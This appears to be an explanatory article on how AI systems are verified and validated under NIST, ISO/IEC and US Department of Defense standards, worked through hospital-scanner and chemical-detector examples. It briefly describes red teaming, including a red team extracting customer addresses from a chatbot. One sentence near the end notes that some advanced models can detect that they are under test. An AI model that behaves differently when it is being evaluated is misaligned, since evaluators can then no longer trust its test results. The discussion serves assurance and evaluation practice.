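# Test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) in AI assurance standards

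## What verification and validation mean

Test, evaluation, verification and validation, or TEVV, is the US government's collective name for the work of checking a system. The terms come from engineers, who did this work on aircraft, weapons and industrial software long before anyone applied it to artificial intelligence (AI). Standards bodies and legislators have since adopted them for AI. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US federal agency for measurement, made TEVV part of its AI Risk Management Framework. Two international bodies, ISO and IEC, publish joint standards on building and managing AI systems. The US Department of Defense has a test policy for AI-enabled equipment. UL 4600 is a safety standard for self-driving vehicles and other autonomous products. The EU AI Act legally requires companies that sell high-risk systems in Europe to do part of this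 checking.

Evaluation is the broadest of the four terms, which do not name separate stages. It covers any documented judgement of how far a system meets stated criteria. Testing is one method of evaluation, in which someone runs a set procedure and measures the result; interviewing users is another. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing, Evaluation, Verification, and Validation* (2025) describes verification and validation as types of evaluation with particular goals. The difference between them matters to anyone who relies on the result, because a system can meet one goal and miss the other.

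### Two questions and two definitions

Barry Boehm, a software engineer at the American defence contractor TRW, gave the difference between verification and validation its best-known wording. It goes back to his papers *Guidelines for verifying and validating software requirements and design specifications* (1979) and *Verifying and Validating Software Requirements and Design Specifications* (1984). The textbook *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* gives the 1984 version, in which validation answers the question "am I building the right product?" and verification answers "am I building the product right?" Both papers, as their titles indicate, concern requirements and design documents, so a team could ask these questions about a plan before anyone had written code.

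In *Seven Basic Principles of Software Engineering* (1983), Boehm reported from work at TRW and IBM that requirements and design errors outnumber coding errors on large projects, and that an error costs more to fix the later a team finds it. He also wrote that testing is impossible without a good requirements specification, "because there is nothing to test against". The remedy was to rewrite vague requirements until a tester could check them. For example, "real-time response to status queries", which gives no number to test against, could be replaced with limits of two seconds for one type of query, ten seconds for another and two minutes for a third.

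ISO 9000:2015, ISO's vocabulary for quality management, formally defines the same distinction. Validation, in the definition that NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) quotes, is "confirmation, through the provision of objective evidence", that a product meets the requirements "for a specific intended use or application". Verification is confirmation, also through objective evidence, that the product meets specified requirements. Because both definitions require objective evidence, a developer's assurance satisfies neither. An assessor verifies a system against its specification, the written requirements that the developer builds to, and validates it against its intended use, meaning the task, users and conditions for which someone wants it.

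NASA engineers verify a product against its approved requirements and validate it against its concept of operations, a separate document that describes how people will use the product in a mission. They validate it under realistic or simulated conditions, with typical users in mind. *From Natural Language Requirements to Graphical User Interfaces* (2026) quotes project-management definitions in which verification is often internal, while validation often involves customers outside the company. Validation requires someone who knows how the product will be used, whereas a developer who has the specification can verify the product alone.

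### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company builds a model that screens medical scans for a disease. The contract's only requirement is that the model find at least 95% of the positive cases in an agreed test set. The set has 2,000 positive scans, so the model must find at least 1,900. It finds 1,920, or 96%, and passes verification.

A hospital then installs the model and needs the same 95% detection rate among its own patients, but its scanners are a different make from those used for the test set. Of 200 patients whom later examinations confirm as positive, the model finds 164 (82%), fewer than the 190 required. With 200 cases, chance could move the measured rate by about five percentage points in either direction, which is too little to explain the 13-point shortfall, so the model fails validation for this use.

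Both results are correct: the product passed verification because it met the only requirement in the contract, and it failed validation because it didn't suit this hospital. The same model might pass validation at another hospital that uses the same scanners as the test set, because validation always applies to a particular use.

Both tests also followed the same procedure, which was to run the model on scans with known answers and count how many it got right. Whether a test serves verification or validation depends on what the assessor compares the result with, and the people who write the specification can change which results count as verification. If the contract had named the hospital's scanners, the same 82% would have been a failure of verification, and the company would have discovered it before delivery. NIST similarly recommends measuring accuracy on test sets that represent the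 conditions of expected use.

Someone could have caught the problem even earlier. In Pezze and Young's textbook, validation applies mainly at the start of a project, when analysts compare the overall specification with actual needs, and at the end, to the final code. Comparing the contract with the hospital's equipment list would have exposed the mismatch before anyone ran the model on a scan.

Engineers, however, have never used the two words consistently. *Introduction to Software Verification and Validation* (Collofello, 1988), a teaching module for the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, calls the terminology "often confusing and conflicting". It defines validation as evaluating software at the end of development to make sure that it is free from failures and complies with its requirements, and verification as checking the products of each phase against the requirements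 set in the previous phase. Under these definitions, the difference is largely one of timing. If the written requirements contain only the 95% figure on the agreed test set, the screening model passes both verification and validation, and neither term covers the trouble at the hospital.

Boehm himself also used the terms loosely. The 1983 paper uses "continuous validation" for a program that compared design documents with one another to find mismatched names, units and formats. On a project with 186 modules, it found more than 50 significant inconsistencies for under $30 of computer time. Pezze and Young class consistency checks between descriptions as verification, so the program's work would not count as validation under their definitions.

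*Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a National Academies committee's review of US Space Shuttle software, reported that software practitioners no longer tried to divide their activities between verification and validation. It traced verification to the Latin for truth and validation to the Latin for being worth something. Armstrong (2011) discussed the same drift in a talk titled "Validation: Losing its Differentiation". There is a fair case for merging the two in daily work, since a bug report is useful whatever heading it comes under, and the Shuttle committee saw the greatest value of the checking in constant feedback between developers and checkers. The case is much weaker for someone who has to accept or reject the finished evidence, because that person needs to know whether anyone checked beyond the specification.

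### Where the pair breaks down for learned models

The invented contract has a worse gap than the one about scanners, because it sets a detection rate for positive cases but no limit on false alarms. A model that flagged every scan as positive would find all 2,000 positive cases and pass verification, but no doctor could use it. More verification would not help, since the assessor would still be measuring against the same incomplete contract.

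Booking.com, the travel site, had a milder version of this problem. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020), a survey of case studies, reports that after deploying 150 models, the company found that better model performance often brought no gain in business value. One reason was that the models were judged by proxies such as clicks, which could increase without an increase in bookings. The company's measures came to include bookings, cancellations and customer service tickets. According to the survey, even defining such measures requires people from modelling, engineering and the business side to work together.

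The practitioners interviewed for *An Exploratory Study of V-Model in Building ML-Enabled Software* (2023) mostly said that "system validation" in data-driven organisations means checking whether a model moves the key business metrics. The usual method is an A/B test, which gives some users the new version and others the old one. This is validation in something like Boehm's sense, since it tests the model on real users in real conditions, but it depends on the company having picked the right metric. It also exposes people to the system before anyone knows whether it works, a risk that is more acceptable for a travel site than for a hospital.

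A second kind of breakdown occurs when no full specification exists. A conventional programmer writes rules, and a specification can state what those rules must achieve. The developer of a learned model supplies examples, often because nobody knows how to write the rule down, and training produces a rule that fits the examples. No document lists the correct answer for every possible scan, for example. Verification then covers only the parts someone has specified, such as processing time, file formats or a hit rate on a sample. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) calls the difficulties of specifying and verifying a machine-learning component "tightly linked", because engineers verify the component against the requirements captured when they specified it.

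Older software has this problem too. *Verification and Validation (V&V)*, a textbook chapter based on the industrial safety standard IEC 61508, says that what a program is intended to do is an informal notion and must partly remain so. Collofello relays a stronger argument from the software-testing researcher William Howden, that a proof of correctness establishes only that one description of a product is equivalent to another. The proof therefore doesn't show that the product is correct unless the formal specification reflects exactly what the users expect.

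So the gap for learned models is a difference of degree, but a large one. Boehm's remedy of rewriting requirements until they are testable works well for response times. A requirement such as "recognises the disease" becomes a hit rate on some collection of scans. That collection then stands in for the missing specification, so whoever chooses the scans decides, perhaps without noticing, what verification will cover.

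### Two other uses of the word

In machine learning, a validation set is data that developers hold back from training so they can tune a model and compare versions of it. They usually hold back a separate test set for a final measurement. Suppose the company in the invented example trained twenty versions of its model and kept the one with the highest score on the validation set. That score helps to rank the versions, but it probably slightly overstates how well the chosen version performs, because the highest of twenty scores is likely to be partly due to luck. It also uses no data from the hospital's scanners. A line such as "validation accuracy: 97%" in a developer's report is therefore not evidence of validation in the engineering sense. Neither is a score on the test set, unless the test data represent the intended use.

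NIST discusses a similar double meaning in "test data", which in AI often means any inputs outside the training data. It considers this harmless as long as readers can tell the two uses apart. Readers may find the two senses of "validation" harder to tell apart, because one report can use both for the same model and give a percentage for each.

A test has construct validity, a term from psychological measurement, if it measures the quality it is meant to measure. Suppose one radiologist had labelled the 2,000 scans as positive by eye, with no biopsy or other confirmation. The model's 96% would then measure agreement with that radiologist. If the radiologist tended to overlook early cases, missing the same cases would not lower the model's score. Repeating the test at the hospital would not reveal the problem if the hospital's labels also came from unconfirmed readings.

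NIST gives the example of an organisation that sets out to measure the security of an AI system but examines only the model. Because this leaves out the infrastructure around the model, the findings do not reflect the security of the system. Weak construct validity of this kind weakens both verification and validation, because both rely on the measurement.

### The main documents

| Document | Publisher | Date | Binding? | Looks at |
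|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 9000, quality management vocabulary | ISO | 2015 | No | Organisation |
| AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 | NIST | 2023, under revision | No | Organisation |
| Outline of a proposed standard on AI TEVV | NIST | 2025 | No | Process |
| ISO/IEC 42001, AI management systems | ISO and IEC | 2023 | No | Organisation |
| ISO/IEC 5338, AI system life cycle processes | ISO and IEC | 2023 | No | Process |
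| DoD Manual 5000.101, operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems | US Department of Defense | 2024 | Yes, within the department | Product |
| UL 4600, evaluation of autonomous products | UL Standards & Engagement | 2020, third edition 2023 | No | Product |
| EU AI Act | European Union | 2024 | Yes | Mainly product |

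## Planning an evaluation with the NIST framework

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations in any sector that design, build, deploy or use AI systems. It divides risk management into four functions. GOVERN covers an organisation's policies and responsibilities, MAP covers the context of a system, MEASURE covers the evidence about it, and MANAGE covers the decisions that follow. Each function has numbered outcomes, such as MAP 1.1, that describe what an organisation should have in place. The organisation's staff choose how to achieve them. Staff also set the pass mark, because NIST does not prescribe how much risk an organisation should accept.

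### From context to decision

The hospital in the invented example learned only after installing the screening model that the model missed 18% of positive cases. If its staff had planned with the framework, they would have started at MAP 1.1 by recording the model's purpose, its users and setting, the applicable laws, their assumptions, and the TEVV measures they needed. That record should include the make of the scanners, because evaluators can validate a system only against a use that someone has described.

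Under MAP 1.6, the people involved must draw out and understand the system requirements. NIST's example is "the system shall respect the privacy of its users". Boehm's objection to "real-time response" also applies to this requirement, because a tester has nothing to test against. The hospital could make it testable, for instance by requiring the software to delete every scan within 30 days, but a team can complete MAP 1.6 with requirements that everyone understands but nobody can verify.

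Under MAP 2.3, the team plans the study's experimental design and considers the availability of suitable and representative data and the construct validity of the test. At this stage, the hospital would decide how to confirm which scans were really positive. This can be the hardest part of the plan because, as NIST warns in an appendix, the true answers for a dataset may be unavailable or may not exist. Once the MAP work is complete, NIST expects the organisation to know enough to make an initial decision on whether to go ahead. The hospital could have turned the model down at this point, or asked the company for results from the make of scanner the hospital uses.

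Under MEASURE 1.1, the team next chooses measures, starting with the most significant risks, and documents any risks it will not or cannot measure. In the invented contract, nobody had set a limit on false alarms. If a team following MEASURE 1.1 had identified false alarms as a risk, it would have had to measure them or record that it hadn't, and the hospital would have had a warning either way.

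Under MEASURE 1.3, the people who regularly assess the system should include internal experts who were not its front-line developers, independent assessors, or both. This is a weak form of independence, since a colleague who reports to the developers' manager would qualify. The team also consults users, outside specialists and affected communities, but only "as necessary per organizational risk tolerance". An organisation that tolerates more risk may therefore consult fewer of the people exposed to it.

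Three outcomes cover the evidence. The team documents its test sets, metrics and tools (MEASURE 2.1), measures performance under conditions similar to those of deployment (MEASURE 2.3), and demonstrates that the system is valid and reliable, noting how far the results may not apply to other conditions (MEASURE 2.5). Following MEASURE 2.3 would have revealed the hospital's problem, provided that someone recognised the scanner as a relevant condition. NIST does not define "similar", and no test can reproduce every feature of a hospital, so the planner has to judge which differences matter. Demonstrating reliability takes more than one trial because NIST defines it as performance without failure over a given period. Organisations often assess the reliability of deployed systems through continued testing or monitoring.

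Under MEASURE 2.13, the team evaluates its own TEVV. The hospital would check whether the 96% on the agreed test set had predicted performance on its own patients. Judging by the 82%, it apparently had not, and a buyer who knew this would give less weight to the company's next test report.

At MANAGE 1.1, someone determines whether the system achieves "its intended purposes and stated objectives" and whether development or deployment should proceed. This phrase roughly matches the engineers' distinction between validation and verification. Intended purposes correspond to validation, and stated objectives correspond to verification if someone has written them as requirements. NIST does not draw this connection, and it gives no rule for a split result such as the screening model's, which met the contract but not the hospital's needs.

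NIST also recommends comparing systems that assist or replace people with a human baseline, though it acknowledges that this is difficult because AI systems perform tasks differently from people. Suppose the hospital's radiologists, working alone, found only 75% of positive cases. The model's 82% would still fall short of the hospital's 95% requirement, but the hospital might reasonably use it as a second reader while looking for something better. Under MANAGE 2.1, the hospital would also consider alternatives without AI, such as hiring another radiologist.

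### Gaps in the wording

The order of these steps is sound, and most of them serve validation. The framework covers verification in much less depth. NIST defines validation in Section 3.1, using the ISO 9000 wording, but never defines verification, although it uses the acronym TEVV throughout.

Appendix A describes TEVV tasks at four points in a system's life. During design and data collection, they may centre on validating assumptions about the intended context. During model building, they include "model validation and assessment", and at deployment they include "system validation". During operation, they consist of monitoring, recalibration by experts, and incident handling. Validation appears in three of the four entries, and verification appears in none. "Model validation" is ambiguous, because a machine-learning developer could take it to mean scoring versions of a model on a validation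 set.

This emphasis can be defended because the framework is about risk, and harm depends on what a system does in use, whether or not it matches its specification. NIST also comes close to verification in the same appendix, where it says that teams can plan tests during design "in accordance with the design requirement". But an organisation that buys a model has to know whether the supplier delivered what the contract required, and a planner who worked only from the four entries could reach deployment without checking this.

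NIST also makes two different recommendations about who should do the checking. In Appendix A, it says that the people who verify and validate should ideally be distinct from those who test and evaluate. In the caption to a diagram of roles, it recommends separating those who verify and validate a model from those who build and use it. A company could follow the first recommendation with two teams of its own developers, one running tests and the other validating, and the second with a single outside team that did all four kinds of work.

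### The 2025 outline

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (July 2025) outlines a future standard on TEVV. It treats verification and validation as two types of evaluation and defines both, which NIST did not do in 2023. It defines testing narrowly, as determining measurable characteristics by a specified and repeatable procedure. Testing therefore includes scoring a system on a fixed dataset and sending it many queries at once to see how it performs under load. An evaluator might combine methods by interviewing users about their needs and then running a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, to see how well the system meets those needs.

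This fills the gap in the 2023 text but conflicts with Appendix A's division of staff as written. If verification is a kind of evaluation, anyone who verifies a system is also evaluating it and cannot be distinct from the evaluators. It would still work to have one team run the tests and another compare the results with the specification or the use. At the hospital, technicians would report that the model found 164 of 200 cases, and a separate assessor would decide what to conclude from that result. The assessor would need to approve the sample of scans in advance, because otherwise the technicians could determine the outcome by choosing easy scans.

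The new scheme allows builders to be separated from checkers, but separating users from checkers fits it poorly because NIST states in the outline that validation requires insight into the user of a system. NIST's own example of validation is an organisation, the future user, checking that a system it is buying meets its business needs. If the hospital kept its radiologists out of the validation, it would lose the people who know most about the work. The radiologists could instead set the requirements and supply the cases, and leave the judgement to someone with no stake in the purchase. NIST plans guidance on the "independence of the assessors" but does not specify in the outline whom they should be independent of.

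### What NIST concedes

The outline lists many things that TEVV cannot do. Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets a precise specification, "is not generally achievable" for large models. Engineers often manage complexity by testing each part of a system and then the connections between parts. This is difficult when one part is a model whose behaviour is unpredictable, because its effects on the other parts are hard to work out. Testing every combination of components and situations is also impractical, since the number of combinations grows far faster than any budget.

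Evaluators will therefore often have to report probabilities. For the screening model, a careful evaluator would report that it finds roughly 77% to 87% of positive cases among patients like the 200 tested. This holds only if the sample resembles the wider group. The result may also become outdated if the hospital replaces its scanners or the company updates the model, so NIST advises continuous or repeated evaluation where the objectives require it.

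NIST writes that evaluators cannot always turn a requirement into testable criteria, and that TEVV may never fully address some heavily debated matters, including some aspects of ethical behaviour. It suggests evaluating such things more loosely. For example, evaluators could break user satisfaction into detailed metrics for automated testing, or leave it as a broad idea and survey users. The metrics would probably give more consistent results but miss part of what satisfaction means. The survey might capture more of it, but would cost more and be less precise.

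If a contract contains a requirement that nobody can make testable, the assessor can report evidence about it but cannot honestly certify that the system meets it. The parties would do better to mark such requirements as unverifiable when they write the contract than to discover the problem at delivery.

Knowledge is also divided along the supply chain. A model's developer understands the model but may never learn how resellers and customers use it, while the end user knows the context but lacks the technical insight. NIST relies heavily on documentation to share this knowledge. Evaluators should explain what they could not measure, how uncertain and how general their results are, and why they prioritized one objective over another. A buyer can use such a report only if the supplier shares it, which the framework cannot require because it is voluntary.

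### How much TEVV covers

NIST invited comments on the outline until 12 September 2025. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, approved of the decision not to prescribe methods in such a fast-changing field. However, in its *2025 HF Comments on NIST TEVV RFI* (2025), the company objected that NIST "frames evaluation exclusively through the TEVV perspective", when AI evaluation is wider than that. It also asked for more diverse evaluation teams, reporting by the wider community, and case studies on problems such as contamination, in which test questions leak into a model's training data.

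Part of this disagreement is about terminology. If evaluation is the general term, as NIST proposes, then TEVV includes all evaluation by definition. Other writers use the acronym more narrowly. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* (2025), a survey of the field, treats TEVV as one of several approaches, one that draws on formal software verification and aims to guarantee a minimum or average level of performance. The survey found it to be among the least common approaches at recent AI venues, and attributes the difficulty of applying it to poor understanding of how many advanced systems work. In an earlier submission to NIST, Wichita State University and its co-signatories likewise identified four schools of AI testing, including a TEVV "school" concerned with certifying systems through precise measurement.

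NIST defines evaluation as a judgement against documented criteria, reached by a documented method, but much useful work on AI starts with neither. For example, users may discover and publicly report a failure that no one had thought to look for. Such reports can supply the criteria for a later evaluation, so Hugging Face's request for community reporting seems worth accepting whichever definitions are adopted. The 2023 framework already covers this in MEASURE 3.3, under which organisations set up ways for users and affected communities to report problems.

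A red team acts as an attacker and tries to make a system misbehave. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defines AI red teaming in *AI Red Teaming* as third-party safety and security evaluation, and calls it a subset of TEVV. CISA points out that engineers have used TEVV on software for more than four decades, and urges AI evaluators to build on that experience. Its definition would exclude a developer's own red team. NIST says in the outline that some uses of the term in AI conflict with one another and with its use in other fields.

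The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted NIST to make adversarial evaluation, including red teaming by people who adopt personas, a foundation of the standard. NIST had planned to put nearly all specific methods in an appendix because many of them are still changing. Moving one method into the main text would give it a status that the others lack, and adversarial evaluation would be the wrong priority for some systems. At the hospital, for example, the main problem was an unfamiliar scanner, which an attacker would have had no reason to try.

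Red teaming can serve both verification and validation. If the specification forbids a chatbot from revealing customers' addresses and a red team extracts one, the chatbot fails verification. If the specification has no such rule, the same discovery shows that the specification is incomplete and counts against the chatbot's fitness for its intended use. Red teaming is also not always testing in NIST's narrow sense, because a team that improvises its attacks follows no repeatable procedure. Red teaming can show that a failure is possible, but it gives little idea of how often ordinary users will encounter it.

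*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) accordingly recommends pairing red teaming with testing. It also recommends moving beyond single automated prompts to longer interactions with varied groups of users, and looking for slower effects such as changes in people's behaviour. In a pilot programme called Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI, NIST (2025) used red teaming alongside tests of the model and trials with users in the field. Evaluators can then use each method for what it can do, without having to choose one as the foundation.

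### The TEVV-Athlon

The outline defines terms but does not cover how to plan an evaluation. In August 2026, NIST published a draft method for doing so, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (NIST AI 200-2). NIST intends the method for all kinds of AI systems, from statistical models to language models and AI agents, and the draft includes an example evaluation built with it.

The method has four stages, which the consultant Larry Marks (2026) names in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*. An organisation first sets out its objectives ("articulate and organize"), then decides what to measure and how ("define and construct"), then carries out the measurements ("apply and measure"), and finally works out what the results mean for its decision ("synthesize and interrogate"). The planning produces a TEVV-Athlon, a set of Events and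 Tools that evaluators use to test the system. These yield data on Blocks, which relate to the concepts the organisation wants to measure.

For the hospital, the first stage might produce two objectives: to find 95% of positive cases and to avoid burdening doctors with false alarms. One Event could be a trial on the hospital's own scanners, and another could be a week of supervised use by radiologists. The Tools could include software for comparing the model's answers with biopsy results, and the Blocks might cover detection, false alarms and the radiologists' workload. In the final stage, the staff would have to consider what the trials left out, such as patients with rare conditions.

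NIST's draft also warns about Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure can stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. The company in the example could keep adjusting its model until it scored 99% on the agreed 2,000 scans, but some of that gain would come from peculiarities of those scans and would not carry over to the hospital. According to Marks, NIST recommends several complementary kinds of evaluation, including real-world testing, so that success does not depend on one benchmark.

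Marks fears that organisations will treat completing the TEVV-Athlon as the goal and accept filled-in forms in place of an understanding of the risk. He would ask of any evaluation what its planners wanted to learn, why they chose those measures, what assumptions they made and what they left untested. These are good questions for a buyer to ask about a supplier's report. But because of the flexibility that Marks values, two organisations can follow the same four stages and produce evaluations that nobody can compare. A regulator or customer choosing between two products would still need some common tests.

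The method emphasises validation more than verification. It starts from an organisation's objectives, and none of its four stages has verification as its stated purpose. A planner can add verification by making conformity with the specification one of the objectives, but must do so on their own initiative.

NIST has not finished any of this work. At the end of July 2026, it still listed the TEVV standard as a draft outline, while the other document in the same pilot project, on describing models and datasets for the public, had reached a full public draft. NIST had not yet published a draft of the TEVV standard that showed which of the commenters' proposals it had adopted. A task group within NIST's AI Consortium is now working on the standard, as the Cloud Security Alliance reported after NIST reorganised the consortium in May 2026. When the draft is ready, NIST will submit it to the committee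 that represents the United States in ISO and IEC's joint work on AI. If the international subcommittee takes it up, NIST will have no more say over the result than any other contributor.

The 2023 framework is also under revision, and NIST could use the revision to define verification and reconcile its two accounts of who should check whom. The definitions of testing, evaluation, validation and verification are still open, and were the first item on which NIST invited comments for the TEVV-Athlon, with a deadline of 6 October 2026.

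## Carrying out the checks under ISO/IEC standards and US military test policy

Once a team has a plan, it has to fit the checks into its ordinary engineering work. ISO/IEC 5338, *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes* (2023), covers this for AI systems. It builds on two older standards, ISO/IEC/IEEE 15288 for systems and ISO/IEC/IEEE 12207 for software, and changes or adds processes where AI systems require it.

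Like the older standards, ISO/IEC 5338 treats verification and validation as separate processes, but it gives engineers more to examine. As the consultancy Software Improvement Group explains in *ISO 5338*, the quality of an AI system depends on the origin and suitability of its data as well as on its code. A team validating the system has to check both that it functions correctly and how robust it is under its operating conditions.

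The larger change is a new process called continuous validation. Under ISO/IEC 5338, the team keeps checking the deployed model and plans the maintenance and retraining it will need as performance declines. Validation of conventional software usually holds until someone changes the software or its use, but a learned model can become unsuitable simply because the data it receives have changed. A spam filter trained on last year's messages, for example, gets worse as spammers change their wording. Verification alone would miss this problem, because the filter still meets any requirement that refers to last year's messages. Continuous validation depends on the team having correct answers to check the model against, and in many uses these arrive late or not at all.

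ISO and IEC are also preparing more detailed guidance. Their draft technical specification 42119-3, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), covers ways to verify and validate AI systems, including formal methods and simulation.

### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers

*Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Management system* (ISO/IEC 42001, 2023) sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work. It is meant for organisations of any size that provide or use AI. Under control A.6.2.4, "AI system verification and validation", an organisation must document its verification and validation measures and specify criteria for their use.

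The phrase "criteria for their use" is ambiguous. *AI system verification and validation*, by the compliance-software company Cyberday, interprets it as rules on how and when staff carry out the checks. On that reading, a company must write down when it tests a model but not necessarily what score counts as a pass. ISO and IEC set no thresholds, such as a minimum accuracy or number of tests. This is reasonable for a standard that applies to film recommendations as well as medical scans, but it leaves the organisation to set the most important number. The control also treats verification and validation as a pair, so a company could document one set of tests under both names without saying whether each test is for verification or validation.

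NIST's published table matching its framework to ISO/IEC 42001 places the guidance for this control beside GOVERN 4.3, an outcome about having organisational practices that make testing possible. That fairly describes what an auditor can confirm. ISO/IEC 42006 (ISO/IEC, 2025) sets separate rules for the bodies that issue certificates, and the certificates again cover the management system.

A certificate therefore shows that auditors examined how an organisation manages its AI work and found that it met the standard. It does not show that any particular system passed its tests or that the tests suited the buyer's use. The company that sold the screening model could have held a valid certificate throughout. An organisation can also exclude a control if it justifies the exclusion in its statement of applicability. A buyer should ask for that statement, the measures and criteria under A.6.2.4,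 and the results for the version on offer.

### Developmental testing

US military policy deals with particular systems and sets more concrete requirements. The Department of Defense divides testing into developmental testing, done while engineers are building a system, and operational testing, in which typical users try it in realistic conditions.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (February 2025) describes a hypothetical detector that samples the air and uses machine learning to recognise chemical weapons. If the contract rewards only a high probability of detecting an attack, training will heavily penalise missed attacks, and false alarms will tend to increase until troops may be unable to use the detector. The department asks developmental testers to find out what the developers are trying to maximise and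 to warn the programme manager if it does not match the mission. This amounts to validating the specification, and testers can do it before the detector is finished.

The definitions in the guidebook are less helpful. The department takes those in the glossary from its policy on simulations, where verification determines whether a model matches its developer's description and specifications, and validation determines how accurately it represents the real world for its intended use. These definitions suit a flight simulator better than a chemical detector, which classifies air samples and does not simulate anything. In the main text, verifying a model means establishing that "learning has been achieved", which testers judge by whether it performs at a reasonable level on data kept out of training. Validating it means establishing that it performs adequately for where and how it is meant to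 be used. That is validation in the engineering sense, but verification no longer checks the model against a specification, because "a reasonable level" is not a written requirement.

The department separates the two questions more carefully for data. To verify the detector's data, testers check that the labels are accurate, that there are enough samples to train a model and that nobody has deliberately corrupted them. To validate the data, they check that the samples cover the whole mission and that any synthetic samples are equivalent to real ones. Perfectly labelled laboratory samples could pass the first set of checks but fail the second because they contained no dust or diesel fumes.

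Testing across operating conditions is harder. Testers of physical equipment often measure performance at planned points and estimate what happens in between. This works for an aircraft because its behaviour mostly changes smoothly and engineers know the exceptions, such as flight near the speed of sound. A learned model can respond very differently to a tiny change in input, and testers usually have no theory to predict where this will happen. The department warns that estimating between test points tends to make such models look more predictable than they are. It recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and using automated searches to find the worst cases.

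Seven months later, the same office published the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers machines that act physically without continuous human control. Its definitions are close to Boehm's. Verification assesses how well a system meets a specification requirement, and validation assesses the system against the sponsor's operational need "in the most realistic environment achievable". A tester working on a self-driving chemical detector would need both guidebooks, which define verification and validation differently.

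Both guidebooks consider human users in testing, even when the machine does most of the work. For example, if a person has to take over when the model becomes unreliable, testers must consider that person's attention, fatigue and response time. In the autonomy guidebook, the department also asks for tests of how people and machines communicate and whether they share an understanding of the situation. It admits that its measures for human-machine teams are not yet mature.

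### Operational testing

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems and live-fire testing of their survivability and lethality. Its glossary defines "validation dataset" but not verification or validation. The department instead asks whether a system is operationally effective, suitable, survivable and, where relevant, lethal. These are mostly questions of validation, because they concern a real mission. Yet the manual uses "verification" for running a model through operational test cases, which an engineer using the September definitions would probably call validation.

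The manual calls for two test sets in addition to the usual training and validation sets. Developers and testers share the first, so that both can measure the finished model in the same way. The second is an independent set that testers withhold from the developers. It must have no examples in common with the other sets and must represent operational conditions, including unfamiliar ones.

Withholding the independent set prevents developers from adjusting the detector to the test, intentionally or not, but it does not make the data realistic. If the testers had collected all their samples in the same laboratory as the developers, the detector could pass the test and still fail in the field.

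The manual is also more specific about people. Testers must assess whether users can predict and interpret what the system does and notice unexpected behaviour in time to react, and whether their instructions are good enough. A highly accurate detector could fail this assessment if soldiers had learned to ignore its alarms.

After a system enters service, the programme manager must have criteria for when to test it again, and testers must help detect changes in the incoming data. The department does not say how large a change must be to count. Its Directive 3000.09 sets stricter rules for autonomous weapons. After the first operational tests, any change must go through verification, validation and testing to confirm that critical safety features still work, and each new operating state requires additional tests. The autonomy guidebook recommends applying the same principles to autonomous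 systems that are not weapons.

Systems that keep learning in service make retesting harder, because a test result applies only to the version tested. The department gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and learns to avoid brown surfaces. The change might be barely noticeable until a mission required the vehicle to cross brown ground.

The two military stages therefore match the two engineering questions only loosely. Developmental testers do most of the verification, but they also examine whether the specification suits the mission. Operational testers mainly validate, but they also map a model's capabilities to its written requirements. The overlap is sensible because a mismatch between contract and mission is cheaper to fix early, but it means that "passed developmental testing" does not mean the same as "verified".

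Manual 5000.101 also leaves a large gap by excluding reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. It focuses on supervised learning, in which developers train a model on labelled examples. The department has meanwhile introduced generative AI across the organisation through the GenAI.mil platform. Its general test policy still applies to such systems, but the manual's detailed rules on withheld data do not.

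### How many tests are enough

Suppose testers want to show that the chemical detector rarely misses an attack. Let *p* be the probability of a miss in each test, and let the tests be independent, so that the result of one does not affect the chances in another. The probability of getting through *n* tests with no misses is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *p*, this probability must be no more than 0.05. A detector with a miss rate of *p* or worse would then get through all the tests at most one time in twenty. Taking logarithms gives the number of tests:

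*n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a miss rate of 1%, the calculation is −2.996 divided by −0.01005, or about 298.1, so the testers need 299 tests. For 0.1% they need 2,995. Dividing three by the target rate gives nearly the same answers. These figures assume that the detector misses nothing during the tests. A plan that allows one miss needs 473 tests to support the 1% claim.

Independence is hard to achieve. If the testers released the same chemical 299 times in one valley on one calm morning, the weather that helped the detector in the first test would help it in all the others. The result also covers only the conditions sampled. To support the 1% claim separately for four kinds of weather on three kinds of terrain, the testers would need 299 tests for each of the 12 combinations, or 3,588 in total. The Department of Defense estimates that the possible conditions for an autonomous system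 could easily number in the billions or trillions, so testers cannot cover them all this way.

Even a random sample can miss a serious weakness. Suppose sandstorms occur on 0.5% of days and the detector never works in them, but works perfectly the rest of the time. Its overall miss rate is 0.5%, so the claim of "below 1%" is true. A random sample of 299 days would contain no sandstorm about 22% of the time, in which case the testers would see no failures. An enemy who knew about the weakness could wait for a sandstorm.

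A larger sample would not show that the requirement was right, either. Like the screening contract, the requirement sets no limit on false alarms, and the tests cannot reveal this omission because every one involves a real attack.

Some advanced models can also detect that they may be under test, so their behaviour during testing is weaker evidence of how they will behave in use.

### Verifying learned behaviour

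Some critics doubt that anyone can verify learned behaviour at all, because there is no specification to verify it against. The Department of Defense accepts part of this criticism. Its autonomy guidebook describes requirements for autonomous behaviour as "often not tractable". One example is a robot arm that must pick up a tool without hitting anything. "The arm shall not contact objects" contradicts "the arm shall grasp the tool", and a list of objects to avoid omits any that nobody thought of. Engineers may end up either specifying every movement, which leaves the autonomous system nothing to decide, or deleting the requirement as untestable.

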